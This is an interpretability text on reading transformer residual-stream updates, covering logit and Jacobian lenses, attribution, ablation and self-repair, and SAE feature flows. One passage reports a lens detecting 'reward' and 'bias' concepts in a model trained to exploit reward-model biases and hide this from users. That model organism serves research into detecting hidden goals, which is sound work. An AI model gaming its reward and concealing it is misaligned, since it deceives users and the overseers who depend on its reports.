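Suppose the vocabulary has three words, "Paris", "Rome" and "river", the stream has one coordinate for each, $W_U$ reads those coordinates directly, and $\gamma$ is 1. The final state is (7, 5, 1), so $s$ is 5. The last update was (0.1, 0.5, 0.1), which has a scale of 0.3, so the state before it was (6.9, 4.5, 0.9).

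| Reading | Paris | Rome | river |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final state | 1.40 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Update, own scale | 0.33 | 1.67 | 0.33 |
| Update, final state's scale | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Final state's reading minus previous state's reading | −0.04 | 0.06 | 0.01 |

With its own scale, the update seems to promote "Rome" more strongly than the whole final state promotes "Paris". But this reading inflates the update's contribution by a factor of 5/0.3, or about 17, and the actual contribution is only 0.10. Both readings rank the words in the same order, so you can use either to name what a layer wrote, but only the reading with the final state's scale shows how much the layer contributed.

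In the last row, the update added a little to "Paris", but the reading for "Paris" fell because the update also made the state longer, and the normalisation then shrank every coordinate.

The example also shows how reading updates can reveal something that reading states does not. The last layer favoured "Rome", but the top of the list doesn't show this because "Paris" is the top word both before and after the update. Masking can therefore occur with a lens as well as with a probe.

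In 2022, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues applied this kind of reading to MLP writes in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*. They treated each write as a change to a running distribution over words and split it into one part per neuron. Since a neuron always writes along the same direction, a researcher needs to read that direction only once. Many directions promoted words with a common theme. Strengthening a few chosen directions reduced the toxicity of GPT-2's text by almost half, which suggests that at least some of the readings describe what the neurons do. The sign of a neuron's activity also matters, because negative activity pushes the neuron's top words down.

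### Direct logit attribution

Reading every update with the final state's scale splits an output score completely. Let $w_v$ be the row of $W_U$ for word $v$, and let $\tilde w_v = \gamma \odot w_v$. With RMSNorm, the score of that word is

$$z_v = \frac{1}{s}\Big(\tilde w_v \cdot h_0 + \sum_{k=0}^{L-1} \tilde w_v \cdot a_k + \sum_{k=0}^{L-1} \tilde w_v \cdot m_k\Big)$$

This is **direct logit attribution**. Researchers usually apply it to the difference between two words' scores, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. In the toy example, the last update contributes 0.10 − 0.02 = 0.08 to the score of "Rome" relative to "Paris".

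The split is exact, but an update's contribution is not the same as the effect of removing it. Without the last update, $s$ would also be smaller, so the lead of "Paris" over "Rome" would be 0.50 instead of 0.40. That is a change of 0.10, while the update's contribution is 0.08 in magnitude. The difference can be far larger for an earlier update, because the outputs of later layers also depend on it.

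*An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* demonstrates the problem in a four-layer model, where heads in layer 2 erase about 90% of an early head's output. Suppose the early head's output adds 2.0 to a word's score. If the erasure is equally strong along that word's direction, the erasing heads together add about −1.8. Direct logit attribution then shows one head strongly raising the score and several lowering it. But the erasing heads are responding to the early head's output, so they would have almost nothing to remove if it were absent. Removing that output would therefore lower the score by about 0.2, not 2.0.

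A researcher who looked only at layer 2 could make the opposite mistake and conclude that its heads were responding to evidence against the word. To correct for this, the researcher can rerun the erasing heads without the early write in their input and attribute the resulting change to the early head. This requires knowing which heads respond to which writes, which the attribution scores do not show.

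### Splitting a probability among the updates

Lu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *TPA*, split the probability of the next token instead of its score. They use the result to detect hallucinations in answers that a model bases on retrieved documents. For each state, they calculate the probability of the token $y$ that the model produced, without normalising the state first:

$$\Phi(h, y) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U h)_y$$

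Each attention or MLP write contributes the change in $\Phi$ that results from adding it to the residual stream. The embedding contributes the initial value of $\Phi$, and a final term accounts for the effect of the last normalisation. The intermediate values cancel in the sum, so the contributions add up exactly to the model's output probability.

The shares credited to individual writes can add up to the exact total without each share being meaningful. Suppose the vocabulary has only two words, which start with equal scores, and two identical writes each add 2 to the same word's score. That word's probability rises from 0.50 to 0.88 after the first write and to 0.98 after the second. The first write is credited with 0.38 and the second with only 0.10, although they are the same vector.

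The normalisation term is also partly a product of the method. In the toy example, the unnormalised final state gives "Paris" a probability of 88%, while the model's output gives it 51%. The method would therefore attribute −37 percentage points to the final normalisation, even though the model never uses the 88% figure.

Lu and colleagues also divide each attention write's contribution among the heads, in proportion to the exponential of each head's direct contribution to the score. Llama 3 8B has 32 heads per layer. If one head adds 1 to the score and the other 31 add nothing, the first receives a share of 8% and each of the others about 3%. Even a head that lowers the score receives a positive share whenever the total is positive. The method then assigns each head's share to the user's question, the retrieved text, the answer so far or the current token, according to where the head attended.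 When the heads' individual contributions are small, the split among these sources mostly reflects where the heads attended on average, not what they wrote.

These problems matter less for detection, because a classifier can use a quantity with no clear causal meaning. Lu and colleagues add up the seven contributions separately for nouns, numerals and other parts of speech, and train a detector on the totals. They report better results than previous methods on five models. Hallucinations were more likely when the retrieved text contributed little to nouns. For a feature search, direct logit attribution is easier to interpret, because it always gives identical writes the same credit.

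### What the sum guarantees

Both methods rely on the state being a sum, and researchers sometimes cite this "linearity" as a reason to trust the logit lens. In *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, Hewitt asks what the stream is supposed to be linear in. A late state is a linear combination of all the writes before it, with every weight equal to 1. But if a researcher adds a vector $v$ to the state at layer $q$, the write of every later block also changes, and the MLPs and normalisations make those changes nonlinear. The resulting change in a later state is therefore not just $v$, or any simple function of $v$.

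Hewitt adds that a network without residual connections is "linear" in the same sense, because its current activation is also a weighted sum of all layer outputs, with a weight of 1 on the latest and 0 on the rest. If such a sum were enough to justify the logit lens, it would also justify using the lens on a network without residual connections.

This comparison settles the question of linearity but leaves out a useful difference. In the network without residual connections, the split trivially gives all the credit to the last layer, whereas in a transformer it has many non-zero terms that direct logit attribution can compare. Hewitt accepts that the final scores are linear in the last normalised state. The split is therefore exact for one completed run, but it doesn't predict what would happen if an update were different.

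Using the logit lens on a middle layer requires the stronger assumption that the model represents words in the same directions there as in the final layer. The architecture doesn't guarantee this. Hewitt suggests that training may favour it, because residual connections make functions that use the additive flow of information easier to learn. Hewitt also recommends judging each method by its results.

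### Trained lenses for the middle layers

The plain logit lens works poorly in the middle of the network. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) used it to read what single units wrote. The writes were legible near the first and last layers but looked like noise between them, where decoding accuracy was about 0.05 to 0.08. A learned linear map for each layer raised accuracy to between 0.30 and 0.36. On the prompt "It was the best of times, it was the", the map showed the steps leading to "worst" six layers earlier than the plain lens did.

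This kind of map is called a **tuned lens**. For each layer, a researcher trains a matrix $A_l$ and a constant vector $b_l$ so that the reading matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible:

$$\mathrm{tuned}(h_l) = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}_f(A_l h_l + b_l)$$

When reading an update with a lens fitted to states, the researcher should leave out $b_l$, which does not depend on the input. Otherwise, every update would appear to promote the same words, and adding up the readings would count the constant once per update. Researchers can also train lenses on the updates themselves. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) does this with one family of lenses for states, attention outputs and MLP outputs. It uses low-rank matrices because full-rank ones would need more than 200 billion parameters for Llama 3 405B.

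A tuned lens is trained to predict the model's output, which is a drawback when looking for hidden features. If a state contains an intermediate result from which the answer is easy to guess, the best-trained map produces the answer instead of the intermediate result. Lenses trained on writes with the same objective have the same problem, so a write that merely tends to occur before a word can look as if it promotes that word.

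### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic introduced a lens that measures influence instead of correlation. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, start from the Jacobian, a matrix of derivatives. Each entry gives how much one coordinate of the final state would change per unit of a very small change in one coordinate of $h_l$. They average these matrices over many prompts, over positions $t$, and over the positions $t'$ from $t$ onwards where the change could have an effect:

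$$J_l = \mathbb{E}_{t,\,t' \ge t,\,\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{l,t}}\right], \qquad \mathrm{Jlens}(h_l) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}_f(J_l h_l)\big)$$

The standard version averages the derivative over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens. A derivative from a single prompt would show how the model uses a direction in that context, while the average shows which words the direction tends to make the model say, now or later. Setting $J_l$ to the identity matrix gives the logit lens. The direction for word $v$ is proportional to $J_l^\top w_v$ (with the final normalisation's $\gamma$ included where necessary), as in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026), a study of Mamba models.

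The difference between the lenses is clearest when an answer depends on an intermediate step that isn't written out. On a prompt that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete with "red" only after identifying Mars, the Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successive depths. The logit lens showed "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers but only meaningless fragments below 58% of the model's depth. The tuned lens showed "red" from 38% onwards.

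Gurnee and colleagues tested this on six types of prompt with known intermediate steps. The Jacobian lens was the best of the three at finding those steps on all six, though it beat the logit lens only slightly on two. It was the worst at predicting the model's next token through most of the network, which is reasonable for a tool meant to show what the model is computing before it answers.

They also intervened on the directions. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answered "8", and "spider" appeared in the middle layers. When they swapped the state's components along the "spider" and "ant" directions, the answer became "6". On 50 similar prompts, such swaps produced the intended answer 54% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. In Sonnet 4.5, swapping the intermediate word took effect earlier than swapping the answer,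 by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. If the "spider" direction worked only because it overlapped with the direction for "8", both swaps should take effect at the same depth.

The lens also revealed a feature that was not visible in the output. The researchers examined a model that others had trained to exploit supposed biases in its reward model and to conceal this from users. At the start of the model's replies, "reward" and "bias" were among the lens's top 25 words in the middle layers, even on prompts such as "What is 17 times 23?". Neither word appeared when the lens was applied to a comparison model without this training, or when the logit lens was applied to the trained model.

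But a lens of this kind covers only a small part of a state. Combinations of about 25 word directions explained at most 10% of the variance beyond what random directions explained. The readings also miss some information that the model uses. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a text with fixed-width lines, it broke the lines in about the right place, but numbers for the line length appeared in the readings only when the researchers asked for the length. Concepts without a single-token name are hard to find ("blackmail" shows up only as "black"), and the readings are mostly noise in the first third of the network.

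Gurnee and colleagues also apply the lens to the weights of components, but not to what a component writes on a particular prompt. They read a transcoder latent's encoder and decoder directions separately. One latent's encoder direction decodes to "water" in several languages and to common French words, and its decoder direction promotes "eau", the French for "water". They read all four weight matrices of an attention head. One head's query side decodes to British spellings such as "colour", and its output side decodes to words such as "Australian" and "Canadian". In text, this head attends from British spellings to the names of Commonwealth countries.

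The formula extends to writes on individual prompts. An MLP write at layer $l$ becomes part of $h_{l+1}$, so it should be read with $J_{l+1}$. An attention write joins the mid state first, so it needs a matrix fitted at that state. That matrix would include the average response of the MLP that follows.

### When a word appears without a write

A researcher may want to use a lens on states to find the layer that wrote a word. With the Jacobian lens, the natural method of comparing successive readings can give the wrong answer. Leaving out the final normalisation, the change over layer $l$ is

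$$J_{l+1}h_{l+1} - J_l h_l = J_{l+1}(h_l + \Delta_l) - J_l h_l = J_{l+1}\Delta_l + (J_{l+1} - J_l)\,h_l$$

The first term is the reading of the update. The second comes from the change of lens between layers and can be large even when the layer's update is zero. For the logit lens, the second term is zero because the matrix is the same at every layer.

The second term has a useful interpretation. $J_l$ includes the average response of layer $l$, while $J_{l+1}$ starts after that layer. Let $D_l$ be the average derivative of the block delta with respect to $h_l$. Ignoring effects on other positions, and assuming that the layer's response is uncorrelated with what later layers do, $J_l \approx J_{l+1}(I + D_l)$. The change in the reading is then

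$$J_{l+1}h_{l+1} - J_l h_l \approx J_{l+1}(\Delta_l - D_l h_l)$$

So the reading changes when the layer departs from its average linear response. Suppose a state contains a feature at strength 4 and the layer usually removes half of it. Each unit of the feature adds 0.5 to a word's score after the layer but only 0.25 before it, because the layer will usually remove half.

| What the layer does | Reading before | Reading after | Part from the update | Part from the change of lens |
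|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removes half, as usual | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Leaves the feature alone | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Adds 2 units | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

In the first row, the word's score stays the same although the layer removed half of the feature. In the second, the score doubles although the layer wrote nothing. Successive readings therefore show when a word becomes more prominent than usual at that depth, but only the reading of the update itself, $J_{l+1}\Delta_l$, shows what the layer added. A tuned lens has the same problem, since its matrix and constant also change from layer to layer.

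*Sparse Readout Prism* points out that the corpus used to fit a tuned or Jacobian lens can influence the words it produces. Gurnee and colleagues tried restricting their corpus in several ways and found no meaningful improvement.

### Replications on Qwen and GPT-2

A team outside Anthropic, working from an advance draft, reproduced several of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B. They used only 25 texts and skipped the first four tokens of each because the vectors there were unusually long. In Anthropic's earlier tests, ten texts were enough for the lens to beat the other two lenses. The replication supports the claim that the lens can find intermediate steps in a model from another developer. But on some of the factual prompts, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the intermediate word, so the evidence that the model computes one before the other is less consistent than in Claude.

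The team also found Chinese tokens meaning "what does it mean" on ambiguous text. For example, these tokens appeared at the line break after "the drummer boy marched in line,", shortly before words for "song" or "poem". When the researchers steered against them, the model became worse at identifying the type of text. This preliminary result suggests that the lens can show the task the model is working on as well as the facts it has recalled.

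Another experimenter compared the Jacobian lens with the logit lens on GPT-2 by measuring how highly each ranked the model's own next token on 60 prompts. The Jacobian lens did worse at all 11 layers tested in the small model (124 million parameters) and at 22 of the 23 tested in the medium model (355 million). This does not contradict Anthropic's result, because the Jacobian lens also did badly on this measure in Claude.

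A second test, of how well each lens predicted the five tokens after that, is harder to dismiss because it should favour a lens that includes effects on later positions. The Jacobian lens was again worse, by 8 to 9 nats of log probability in the small model. Part of the problem may be the long vectors at the start of a text. Leaving out the first 16 or 32 positions when fitting the lens improved its average rank in the early layers from about 8,300 to 1,900 and 400 respectively, though it still lost every comparison.

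Neither GPT-2 test looked for unspoken intermediate steps, which the lens is mainly used to find. The tests show that the method does not automatically improve on the logit lens, so a researcher should check it on prompts with known intermediate steps before using it on a new model. The choice of measure also matters. When the experimenter set all but the largest 1% of the entries in $J_l$ to zero, the lens scored better than the logit lens at 7 of 11 layers, but its top word was always one of nine common filler words.

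### Features that only later layers use

A layer may write a feature that no word describes, such as a variable that controls where a later head attends. Direct logit attribution gives this feature a small score because the feature affects the output only through other blocks. The logit lens also misses such features. It still returns a list of top words, since almost any direction overlaps with some rows of $W_U$, but the list may be meaningless.

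The Jacobian lens includes a feature's effects through later blocks, but it averages them over contexts. Suppose a feature raises the score of "yes" by 1 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 1 in the other half, depending on the question's wording. The average effect is zero, so the lens shows no effect on "yes", even though the feature changes the score in every context.

A flat list of scores is a warning sign. Gurnee and colleagues measured how sharply each SAE feature's scores peaked on a few words. A feature for numerical limits peaked sharply on words such as "limit", while one for the loop variable in a countdown loop had almost no peak. Apart from features that mainly trigger the next word, at most about 15% of the dictionary at any layer had a clear enough peak. Most features in a state would therefore be hard to identify from a list of words, and there is no obvious reason features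 in updates would be easier.

Query Lens, a 2026 extension of the logit lens, reads a sparse feature through the later modules that take it as input. It uses the feature's encoder as well as its decoder, and it produced coherent sets of words for some features that the logit lens could not interpret.

The basic idea is easiest to see with an attention head. Leaving out the normalisations, if a layer writes a feature along direction $d$ and a later head copies it to another position, the head's contribution to the output scores is proportional to

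$$W_U W_O W_V\, d$$

When an attention head attends to a feature $d$, its output can promote clear words even when $W_U d$ looks like noise. A different head may turn the same feature into different words, so an update can have several valid readings. Query Lens proposes that later modules read features through subspaces that differ from layer to layer. If this is right, no single vocabulary lens can show everything that an update contributes. A reading through one head shows only what that head would write if it attended to the feature, which it may not do on a given prompt.

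## Testing whether a feature found in an update matters

A probe, a dictionary or a vocabulary lens can show that an update contains a feature, but not that the model uses it. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two cross-layer transcoder latents that were both active on the word "green" when researchers asked a model for the colour of grass. The latents were in similar middle layers and directly promoted similar words. Suppressing one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect.

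To find out whether a model uses a feature, a researcher has to change the feature and see what else changes. A probe can detect a feature that the model doesn't use, because a later block responds to a direction only if its weights read that direction, and the probe's accuracy doesn't depend on those weights. The feature may also be a by-product, like the negative copies of its input that an MLP writes through nearly closed gates.

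### Four interventions

Let $u$ be the update in which the researcher found the feature, and let $d$ be the feature's direction, with length 1. Let $\mu$ and $\mu'$ be the average values along $d$ in the update and in the layer state, respectively.

| Intervention | Change | What the result measures |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the feature from the write | Replace $u$ with $u - (d^\top u - \mu)\,d$ and rerun all later layers | The effect of what this component wrote along $d$ |
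| Remove the feature from the state | Replace $h$ with $h - (d^\top h - \mu')\,d$ and rerun all later layers | The effect of everything along $d$, whichever layers wrote it |
| Remove one layer's write from one later layer's input | Give layer $l$ the input $h_l - \Delta_s$ and rerun only that layer | How much layer $l$ depends directly on what layer $s$ wrote |
| Insert the feature elsewhere | Add $d$ at a chosen strength to a run that lacks the feature | Whether the feature is enough to produce the behaviour |

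Removing a feature from the write and removing it from the state can give opposite results. In the earlier masking example, the direction $w$ held both old content and the new label. Removing the state's value along $w$ deletes both, so any change in the output could come from losing the old content alone. Removing the label from the write leaves the old content in place.

The write test fails when many layers build a feature together. In the earlier example, 25 layers each add a little of a label, so removing it from one write only lowers its total strength from 5 to 4.8. The output may hardly change even if the model depends heavily on the label. Removing the label from the state would reveal that dependence.

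Subtracting a layer's write from the input of one later layer can miss indirect use. Suppose layer 5 writes a feature and layer 6 copies it to a new direction. Subtracting layer 5's write from layer 9's input leaves the copy, so layer 9 may behave as before.

An insertion test needs a control vector of the same length, since almost any large vector will disturb the output. Later layers may also weaken the inserted vector. Patrawala and colleagues found that the next layer's ability to oppose a write starts to decline once the write is more than twice its normal size. They suggest that this opposition may be one reason steering a model can require up to ten times a feature's highest natural strength.

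### When later layers compensate

When a researcher removes a component, later components often change in a way that partly restores the behaviour. This self-repair makes the removed component look less important than it was. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the later components were already opposing the component in the normal run, and that removing it ends this opposition rather than triggering a response to damage.

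Ahmad and colleagues had four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judge whether statements were true. In each model, they found one or two neurons so important that giving them their values from a matching statement with the opposite truth value cut the score gap between the right and wrong answers by 53% to 57%. They then varied the signal in these neurons on a scale $\lambda$. The normal value is 1, the value from the opposite statement is −1, and the midpoint is 0. For a later unit $r$, such as a single neuron, the contribution to the score gap was close to a straight line:

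$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

Suppose $\mathrm{own}_r$ is 0.4 and $\gamma_r$ is −0.9. The unit contributes −0.5 in the normal run and +0.4 when the signal is removed ($\lambda = 0$). It follows the same rule in both runs, even though it appears to start compensating when the signal is removed. If the signal directly adds 2.0 to the gap, removing it lowers the gap by only 1.1, because the unit's contribution rises by 0.9. The signal's net effect is therefore 1.1, which understates what it contributes before later units offset part of it.

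Of 81 later directions, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 had a negative slope, meaning they opposed the signal, and the other 16 reinforced it. Lines fitted at three values of $\lambda$ predicted the results at two others, with an $R^2$ of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model. A unit that switched on only after damage would not give a straight line. In GPT-2 small, on a task that requires naming the right person, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the same rule, and all seven opposed the signal.

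Ahmad and colleagues tested only directions that promote or suppress words about truth, so the ratio of 52 to 16 may not hold elsewhere. The response also levels off beyond $\lambda = -1$. The size of the slope correlated with how well the important neuron's writing direction matched the later unit's reading weights, so a researcher can list the later units likely to counteract a write before removing it.

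The replacement value also matters. Suppose a neuron has a value of 3 on a true statement and 1 on the matching false one. Setting it to 2 in both cases would remove the difference, but setting it to zero doesn't. For the true statement, zero corresponds to $\lambda = -2$, which is beyond the value for the false statement. For the false statement, it corresponds to $\lambda = 2$, which strengthens the original signal. Zero is a more natural choice for a sparse dictionary latent, which is zero on most tokens.

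Some compensation doesn't depend on the direct connection between two components. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) compares removing a set of attention heads that retrieve information with removing their output only from the inputs of selected later heads. On average, backup heads contributed more after the full removal but not after the narrower cut. The contribution of heads that normally suppress copied words did rise after the narrower cut, as one would expect if they read the retrieval heads' output directly and counteract it. In Pythia-410M, the suppression fell almost to zero as the researchers removed ten retrieval heads one by one.

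Neighbouring layers can also compensate for a missing write. When Patrawala and colleagues removed one layer's write from the next layer's input, the next layer's write pointed partly in the same direction as the removed one, most strongly in early layers. They caution that such an input never occurs in normal use, and that this effect may be separate from the cancellation they found in ordinary runs.

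A small effect after removing a feature is weak evidence that the model doesn't use it, because later layers may compensate for the removal. To measure the direct effect on the output, a researcher can repeat the removal while holding all later components at their values from the original run. The difference between the two results shows how much the later layers' responses contribute.

### State features and update features together

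An update may produce a feature in the next state only when combined with what the state already contains. Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026), in *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, searched for such combinations at layer 8 of Pythia-160M. They trained three SAEs, one each on the state before the layer, the MLP write, and the state after the layer. Each had 33,024 latents, with 100 active per token. Pythia runs attention and the MLP in parallel, so the MLP reads the same state the first SAE was trained on.

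They looked for triples consisting of a state latent $s$, an update latent $u$ and a target latent $t$ in the next state. The interaction score measures whether $s$ and $u$ together predict more of $t$ than one would expect from their separate associations with it:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[t \mid s,u] - \mathbb{E}[t \mid s] - \mathbb{E}[t \mid u] + \mathbb{E}[t]}{\mathrm{std}(t)}$$

Here $\mathbb{E}[t \mid s,u]$ is the target's average activation on tokens where $s$ and $u$ are both active. Suppose the target averages 0.1 overall, 0.5 when $s$ is active, 0.7 when $u$ is active and 3.1 when both are, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The score is then (3.1 − 0.5 − 0.7 + 0.1)/0.5 = 4. If the two associations added up, the target would average 1.1 when both were active, and the score would be 0.

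Droste and colleagues could not test every combination, so for each token they multiplied the activations of $s$ and $u$ by the change that the MLP made to $t$, and kept the triples with the largest products. Over 20 million tokens, this gave 199 million candidates. They reduced these candidates to 262,735 by filtering on how often the latents occurred together.

To test a triple, they took tokens where $s$ and $u$ were both active, subtracted the update latent's contribution from the MLP write, and encoded the resulting state again. They counted an effect as strong if the target's average activation changed by at least two of its standard deviations:

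$$A_z = \frac{\mathbb{E}[t \mid s,u] - \mathbb{E}[\tilde t \mid s,u]}{\mathrm{std}(t)}, \qquad |A_z| \ge 2$$

where $\tilde t$ is the activation after the removal. They also ran a smaller check on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, using published SAEs and testing only the 30,000 highest-ranked triples. The cosines in the table compare the target's decoder direction with those of the state latent and the update latent.

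| Result | Pythia-160M | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Triples after filtering | 262,735 | 231,198 |
| Triples tested by removal | 262,735 | 30,000 |
| Triples with a strong effect | 38,125 | 12,139 |
| Share of these with both cosines below 0.7 | 88.0% | 53.6% |
| Share of these with both cosines below 0.4 | 62.1% | 18.9% |

Matching decoder directions would therefore miss most of the strong effects in Pythia, but a strong effect is still more likely when the cosine is high. Among Pythia triples whose update and target directions had a cosine of at least 0.7, 70.2% had a strong effect, compared with 14.5% of all triples. Direction was a much better guide in Gemma, where the 30,000 triples with the highest cosine between update and target included 68.2% of the strong effects. However, the Gemma sample is too restricted to show how many strong effects decoder matching would miss overall.

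The removal test is less demanding than it sounds. No later layer runs between the removal and the measurement, so compensation cannot affect the result, but neither can any use that the model makes of the feature. The only step in between is the target SAE's encoder. As long as the target stays among the 100 active latents, its activation changes by

$$z_u\,(e_t \cdot d_u)$$

where $z_u$ is the update latent's activation, $d_u$ its decoder direction and $e_t$ the target's encoder direction. A researcher could predict much of the effect from the weights by comparing an encoder with a decoder, instead of two decoders. Some of the 88.0% may therefore reflect the difference between the encoder and decoder directions of an SAE latent, and not a special interaction with the state.

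The threshold is also easy to reach for a rare latent. With 100 of 33,024 latents active at a time, the average latent is active on 0.3% of tokens. If such a latent always has the same strength when active, its standard deviation over all tokens is about 5.5% of that strength. A drop of 11% from that strength then counts as a strong effect.

The main test never removes the state latent $s$, so it cannot show that $s$ is necessary. Several triples can also share the same $u$ and $t$, so the total of 38,125 may count one effect many times. Droste and colleagues separately removed the state latent and measured the change in the update latent. It reached two standard deviations in 91.9% of the 4,096 highest-ranked pairs, with a median of 40.6. This supports the first half of the proposed chain, from state to update, though some dependence is inevitable because the MLP computes its write from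 the state.

Droste and colleagues did not measure the model's output, so none of these triples establishes an effect on behaviour. For a feature search, their results are mainly a reason not to name an update latent after a state latent it resembles, because the latents it changes most may point in quite different directions.

### Removing a layer's write from later layers

The rule probes of Zhang and colleagues left open whether later layers use what the middle layers write. Their layer-removal experiments measure how much a later layer's update changes after an intervention on an earlier layer $s$:

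$$D(s,l) = \frac{\lVert \Delta_l - \tilde\Delta_l^{(s)} \rVert_2}{\lVert \Delta_l \rVert_2}$$

Here $\tilde\Delta_l^{(s)}$ is the update of layer $l$ after the intervention. If the original update is (3, 4) and the new one is (3, 1), the disturbance is 3/5, or 0.6.

Zhang and colleagues used four interventions:

1. They skipped layer $s$ while the model read the prompt and while it generated the answer.
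2. They skipped it only while the model read the prompt, to see whether what it wrote there affected later tokens.
3. They subtracted the layer's write from the input of one later layer and reran only that layer.
4. They repeated the subtraction but measured only the positions of later generated tokens.

On problems from GSM8K, all four interventions tended to cause the largest disturbances when the removed layer was in the middle of Qwen3-8B. The subtraction experiments are the most specific, because a change in layer $l$ can only come from its altered input. The researchers report the same broad pattern in two other Qwen3 models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, though it was less sharply localised in Gemma. The results are shown as heat maps without numbers, so it is hard to judge how much the layers differ.

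A large disturbance could also mean that the removed write was long. The formula divides by the length of the later layer's update but not by the length of the removed write. Subtracting any long vector also changes how the normalisation rescales everything else. If the subtraction shortens the state by 10%, the remaining content reaches the layer about 11% stronger. Subtracting a random vector of the same length would show how much of the disturbance depends on what the write contains.

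The experiments also don't connect the disturbance to the abstract rules that the probes found. Zhang and colleagues removed whole updates, which also contain everything else the layer computed. They could have removed only the directions that the rule probe reads and checked whether the model still completed the patterns.

The accuracy tests covered only the removal of attention heads. The heads were ranked by how well pairs of heads jointly predicted their next activity, minus how well they did so through information both heads shared, with activity measured only as the length of a head's output at each step. In Gemma 3 12B, accuracy on GSM8K fell most when the highest-ranked heads were removed first, moderately when heads were removed at random, and least when the lowest-ranked heads were removed first. The other models showed a similar trend. The highest-ranked heads therefore matter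 for the task, but the ranking does not identify which features they write.

### Writing a change back to an earlier layer

*Write Back the Δ* is an insertion test on everything that a model adds between two depths. On the model's second reading of a text, the researchers add a vector $p$ from the first reading to the state at an earlier layer $i$:

$$\tilde h_i = \beta h_i + \alpha\,\frac{\lVert h_i \rVert}{\lVert p \rVert}\,p$$

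The fraction gives $p$ the same length as the state, $\alpha$ sets the strength of the feedback, and $\beta$ sets how much of the existing state remains. The study compared three choices of $p$: the full state at a later layer $j$, the earlier state $h_i$, and the increment $h_j - h_i$. Everything else stayed the same within each model. The table gives perplexity on 64 passages of web text, where lower is better.

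| Model | Later layer → earlier layer | No feedback | Full later state | Earlier state | Increment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 11 → 4 | 30.77 | 29.70 | 31.11 | 29.21 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 18 → 9 | 23.69 | 22.79 | 23.90 | 21.86 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 35 → 16 | 42.97 | 41.46 | 43.45 | 40.23 |
| Qwen3 4B | 26 → 13 | 25.56 | 24.63 | 25.60 | 24.03 |

Feeding back the increment lowered perplexity by 5.1% to 7.8%, compared with 3.5% to 3.8% for the full state. Feeding back the earlier state, $h_i$, raised perplexity slightly. This last comparison tests the effect of changing the state's length, because adding a multiple of $h_i$ to $h_i$ only rescales it. In Qwen3 4B, the method restores the original length after each addition, so this feedback should change almost nothing, and perplexity rose by only 0.14%.

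The increment may outperform the full later state partly because feeding back the full state delivers less of the increment. The full state is the sum of the earlier state and the increment. If these two parts have equal length and are at right angles, rescaling their sum to the standard length leaves each part at 71% of that length. At the same $\alpha$, feeding back the full state then delivers only 71% as much of the increment as feeding back the increment alone. In the four models, the full state achieved between about half and 70% of the increment's improvement, so this difference could account for much of the gap.

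A second experiment makes it less likely that this explanation fully accounts for the result. The researchers kept the language model frozen and trained a small network to set which layers to connect and how strongly, up to a limit. They trained one version to feed back increments and another to feed back full states, so each had its own learned strengths. For Gemma 3 4B, perplexity on web text was 23.8 without feedback, 22.1 with full states and 20.9 with increments. Accuracy on the science questions of ARC-Challenge was 56.2% without feedback, 55.9% with full states and 58.4% with increments.

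Feeding back increments with a trained network raised average accuracy over eight benchmarks from 40.5% to 42.8% in Gemma 3 1B, from 58.3% to 60.6% in Gemma 3 4B, and from 67.9% to 70.0% in Qwen3 8B. The gains were largest on questions that require combining facts from several passages. In Gemma 3 4B, accuracy rose from 49.4% to 53.5% on HotpotQA and from 38.5% to 43.2% on 2WikiMultiHopQA. An earlier method that feeds back full states gained only 0.2 and 0.1 points on these two benchmarks, but it lacks the trained network, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from using increments.

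These results are good evidence that a model can use an isolated change better than the full state that contains it. They don't identify a feature, because each increment in the table combines the writes of 7 to 19 layers. They also come from a connection the researchers added, so they don't show what the original model does with its own updates.

### Which features change behaviour

A feature's connections to later features can help researchers choose which candidates to test. Of the two "green" latents in the earlier example, the one that had no effect on the answer about grass connected mainly to later latents for hexadecimal colour codes. When Anthropic's researchers asked the model for the hex value of green, suppressing that latent changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue. So if removing a feature has no effect on a few prompts, that doesn't prove the feature is inert.

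The researchers tested this approach on ten groups of three to five similar-looking latents. In each group, only one latent changed the model's answer when suppressed, and Claude Opus 4.7 guessed which one. The score is the correct latent's position in Claude's ranking, from 0 for first place to 1 for last, so random guessing averages 0.5. Connections to later latents came from the transcoder's weights, adjusted for how often each pair of latents was active together.

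| Information about each latent | Average score |
|---|---|
| Text that activates it most | 0.457 |
| The same text and the words it directly promotes | 0.446 |
| The same text and its connections to later latents | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The guesses were barely better than chance when based only on the activating text. Adding the words that a latent directly promotes helped little, while adding its connections to later latents helped more. This fits the idea that many writes affect the output through other layers. But the results are preliminary and cover only ten groups, and even the best score is far from 0.

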